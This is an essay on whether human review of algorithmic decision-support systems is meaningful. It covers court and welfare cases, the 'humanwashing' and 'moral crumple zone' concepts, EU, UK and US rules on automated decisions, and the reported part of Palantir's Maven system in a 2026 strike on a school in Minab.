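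Green's best evidence for this comes from the courts. Wisconsin's Supreme Court acknowledged that a risk score called COMPAS was imperfect but allowed judges to use it in sentencing because they kept their discretion. Indiana's Supreme Court made a similar argument about other risk scores. The company behind COMPAS had written that staff should override the score "as appropriate", which left staff to find its mistakes. In Pennsylvania, Allegheny County's welfare department defended the score used at its child-abuse hotline partly by pointing to its workers' willingness to use their own judgement.

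These examples show officials and judges using human discretion to justify a system. They don't show that anyone would have abandoned the system without that justification, so a weak oversight rule may still be better than none. Green's point about false reassurance is stronger, because an agency that believes its staff will catch mistakes has less reason to look for them itself.

Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it needs an algorithm, with evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it was approved. Green doesn't want to ban algorithms or remove the person, but promising human oversight would not be enough to justify a system that was untrustworthy or violated people's rights.

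This would move much of the scrutiny to the stage when a model is easiest to test, but the standard would be demanding. Many systems could meet the first requirement, since people in experiments usually decide better with a system than without one, but far fewer agencies could show that their staff reliably catch the system's mistakes.

### What "in the loop" can hide

Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop" itself. They call its misuse "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which a company overstates how environmentally friendly it is.

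Wilson and colleagues think the phrase "in the loop" blurs the difference between controlling a system and being kept informed about it. In engineering, a control loop is a circuit. A robot's sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to its motors. A remote supervisor is in this loop because she sees what the robot does and can change what it does next. A welfare official who receives a copy of each automated decision is in the loop only in the everyday sense of being informed, but the public may assume she controls the outcome. She may also never find out what happened to the family concerned, in which case she can't learn from the result.

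One way to assess human oversight is to ask what effect the reviewer has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. An organisation could answer if it records overrides and follows up the results, but not if it only knows that somebody clicks "approve".

The paper is an argument about language and doesn't count how often companies misuse the phrase, so it can't show how common humanwashing is. Wilson and colleagues hope to fill part of this gap by surveying people who do such work, asking among other things how often they override the system. A low override rate would be hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean that people barely check the system's output or that the system is nearly always right.

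### The nearest person takes the blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to such a person after an accident. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out. The light showed only whether the system had sent the valve a signal to close. A presidential commission called the operators' actions the major factor in the accident, although it also blamed their training and the design of the control room.

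Sometimes the person deserves part of the blame. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, and relied on one person to stay alert through uneventful hours. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

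Decision support is especially likely to create a moral crumple zone, because a person always makes the final decision. If a patient dies, a lawyer will ask the surgeon why she ignored the alert or, if she followed it, why she didn't trust her own judgement.

A judgement model can extend blame to the expert it copies. If a system follows a commander's priorities, she might have to answer for a decision she never saw that was based on information she didn't have. Before using either kind of system, a hospital or an army could at least put in writing who is responsible for the data, the model and staffing levels.

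### When review can work

People who favour human review can reply that many of these failures involve reviewers who lacked the time they needed to examine a case, the authority they needed to change the decision, or information that didn't come from the system.

The best evidence for this reply comes from Allegheny County, where hotline staff caught many of the scores that a technical fault had distorted. Green acknowledges them as an exception. They had time to look up the original records, considerable authority to depart from the score, and the caller's account. Because this evidence comes from one county, it shows that review can work but not how often it does.

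Other cases suggest that one or two of these conditions aren't enough. American bail judges have full authority to overrule a risk score, and most of them use that authority badly. The clinical officers in the Kenyan trial could examine the patient and ignore the model's alerts, but they had little time to think about the alerts. Green reports that police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. A call to his employer might have given them independent information about where he had been.

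Time is the easiest of the three to calculate. Suppose four officials each have six hours a day to review 480 automated decisions. Together they have 1,440 minutes, or three minutes per decision. If it takes 15 minutes to check the original records, they can properly review only 96 of the 480. The office could choose those 96 partly at random and admit that nobody has reviewed the rest. It would learn more about the system's mistakes than if the officials glanced at all 480, but it could no longer claim that a person had reviewed every decision.

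### Why it pays to call a system "support"

That claim can be valuable because European, British and American rules all treat a system differently depending on what a person does with its output.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them significantly. It makes exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that other laws authorise. The right doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, so an organisation can avoid it by adding a reviewer. European regulators' guidance, which Green quotes, requires the person's involvement to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

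The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The ruling makes it harder to disguise an automated decision as advice, but it may also discourage organisations from measuring how their staff use a score. Suppose a bank finds that its staff follow the score in 98% of cases. The staff may be careless, or the score may be very good, but either way the figure is evidence that they draw strongly on it. A cautious bank might prefer not to collect the figure, and then it would not find out whether its reviewers were useful.

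In 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a later draft by the member states left this change out. The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations on the final text were still to come. The existing Article 22 therefore still applied in December 2026.

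Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations using a high-risk system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing each case.

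These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* set new start dates in July 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that, according to National Law Review, include employment, education, credit and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

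The AI Act also creates a reason to describe a system as decision support. In fields such as education and employment, a system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work. Another exemption covers systems that detect when someone departs from their earlier pattern of decisions, provided the system isn't meant to replace or influence that person's assessment without proper human review. A university could argue that this covers a model that compares an admissions tutor's decisions with her past ones. But the exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, and a model that assesses applicants from their personal data might well do so.

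Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make most significant decisions by computer alone, with tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records. When there is "no meaningful human involvement" in such a decision, they must tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and get a person to intervene.

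British organisations therefore have less reason than European ones to pretend that a person made a decision, since they can usually admit that it was automated. But they can still avoid the safeguards by involving someone in a way that counts as meaningful. Green's criticism of such safeguards also applies, because affected people have to know about their right to human review and request it after the harm has begun.

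The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Under a 2016 law, software for clinicians is not a device if it meets certain conditions. For instance, it can't analyse medical images or signals, and clinicians must be able to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A company whose product meets all the conditions can sell it without FDA review.

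The FDA's current guidance, from January 2026, is more relaxed than the 2022 version. For example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But it still considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation in an emergency. So a program that suggests diagnoses for a kidney clinic might avoid FDA review, but one that ranks patients in an emergency department would probably need it.

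The American rule depends on what clinicians can review, but they may not review it well. The dermatology physicians who could read the sources behind CORA's answers still often accepted wrong answers that a source seemed to support. The rule also fits judgement models poorly. If a model recommends an option only because a certain surgeon would choose it, there is no medical reason for the clinician to evaluate. A developer could add one, but it might have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

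### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The AI Act doesn't cover purely military systems, although the volume of recommendations can put even more pressure on reviewers in a war. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence from many sources and choose targets faster. Maven is decision support, because it recommends targets and people decide whether to strike them.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based partly on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

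This is not the time that each reviewer had. Many people worked at once, and they could review some targets before the war began. The average time per target is

(number of reviewers × hours each worked) / number of targets

The Pentagon hasn't published the first two figures. Bloomberg's sources said that work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and that the pace left less time for additional checks.

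Torpey also reports cuts to the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm. The team at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, shrank from ten people to one. If checking one site against recent satellite images and public maps took an hour, ten people working ten hours a day could check 1,000 sites in ten days, while one person would need 100 days. Nobody from the civilian harm teams reviewed the school in Minab, in southern Iran, before the missiles were launched.

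Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the programme behind these teams began in 2022 and called for deeper planning before an attack, including maps of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. Some may have been defending their own work, but the programme did provide information from outside the targeting database, which is what reviewers need most.

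A larger number of targets means more mistakes and less time to catch them. If 1% of the records behind 1,000 targets are out of date, ten targets are wrong. Reviewers who catch 90% of the mistakes will miss one, and hurried reviewers who catch half will miss five.

There is little evidence that AI has made American targeting safer. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found that civilian harm in Somalia rose when the US introduced early military AI there, and found no sign that the technology reduced harm. The rise may have had other causes, such as a change in the number or type of strikes.

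### What is known about Minab

On the first day of the war, two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Torpey puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, while Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, puts it at 175 or more.

There is strong evidence that the building was a school and looked like one. Satellite images suggest that by 2017 it was walled off from the military base next door and had its own entrances. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

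The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is also strong, although the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility and President Trump blamed Iran in March. Turse reported that month that a Pentagon inquiry had found a US "targeting error". In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

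Maven's part is much less certain. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said outdated records listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that it came out of Maven as a recommended target for the first day. They said some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on the system and expected it to flag old or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders can't check these accounts or tell whether a slower process using the same records would have spared the school.

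Palantir told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that it isn't responsible for the data in Maven or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". According to two people who know its Pentagon contracts, the government is mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. The new features suggest that software could have done some of the checking that users apparently expected, though they don't prove that the old version was defective.

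Maven reportedly used Anthropic's language model, Claude, at the time. According to The Next Web in June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If he is right about the final decision, someone could have stopped the strike. His reported statement doesn't cover what that person saw, how long they had to decide, or whether they had any reason to doubt the record.

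A judgement model trained on the decisions of careful targeting officers would probably have approved the school as a target if it had seen only the outdated record, and the officers themselves might have done the same. But the model's developers could have tested it before the war on hundreds of schools and hospitals with false military labels. The Pentagon could have tested Maven and its users in a similar way, by putting false records into an exercise and counting how many the staff caught. That would have shown whether the staff were checking the records or relying on Maven to do it.

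The UN mission held the United States responsible as a state, regardless of who or what selected the target. It found that the US had not done "everything feasible", as the law required, to check whether the school was a military target. That finding doesn't identify who inside the military should have checked the record. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. By late September, the Pentagon had not answered publicly.
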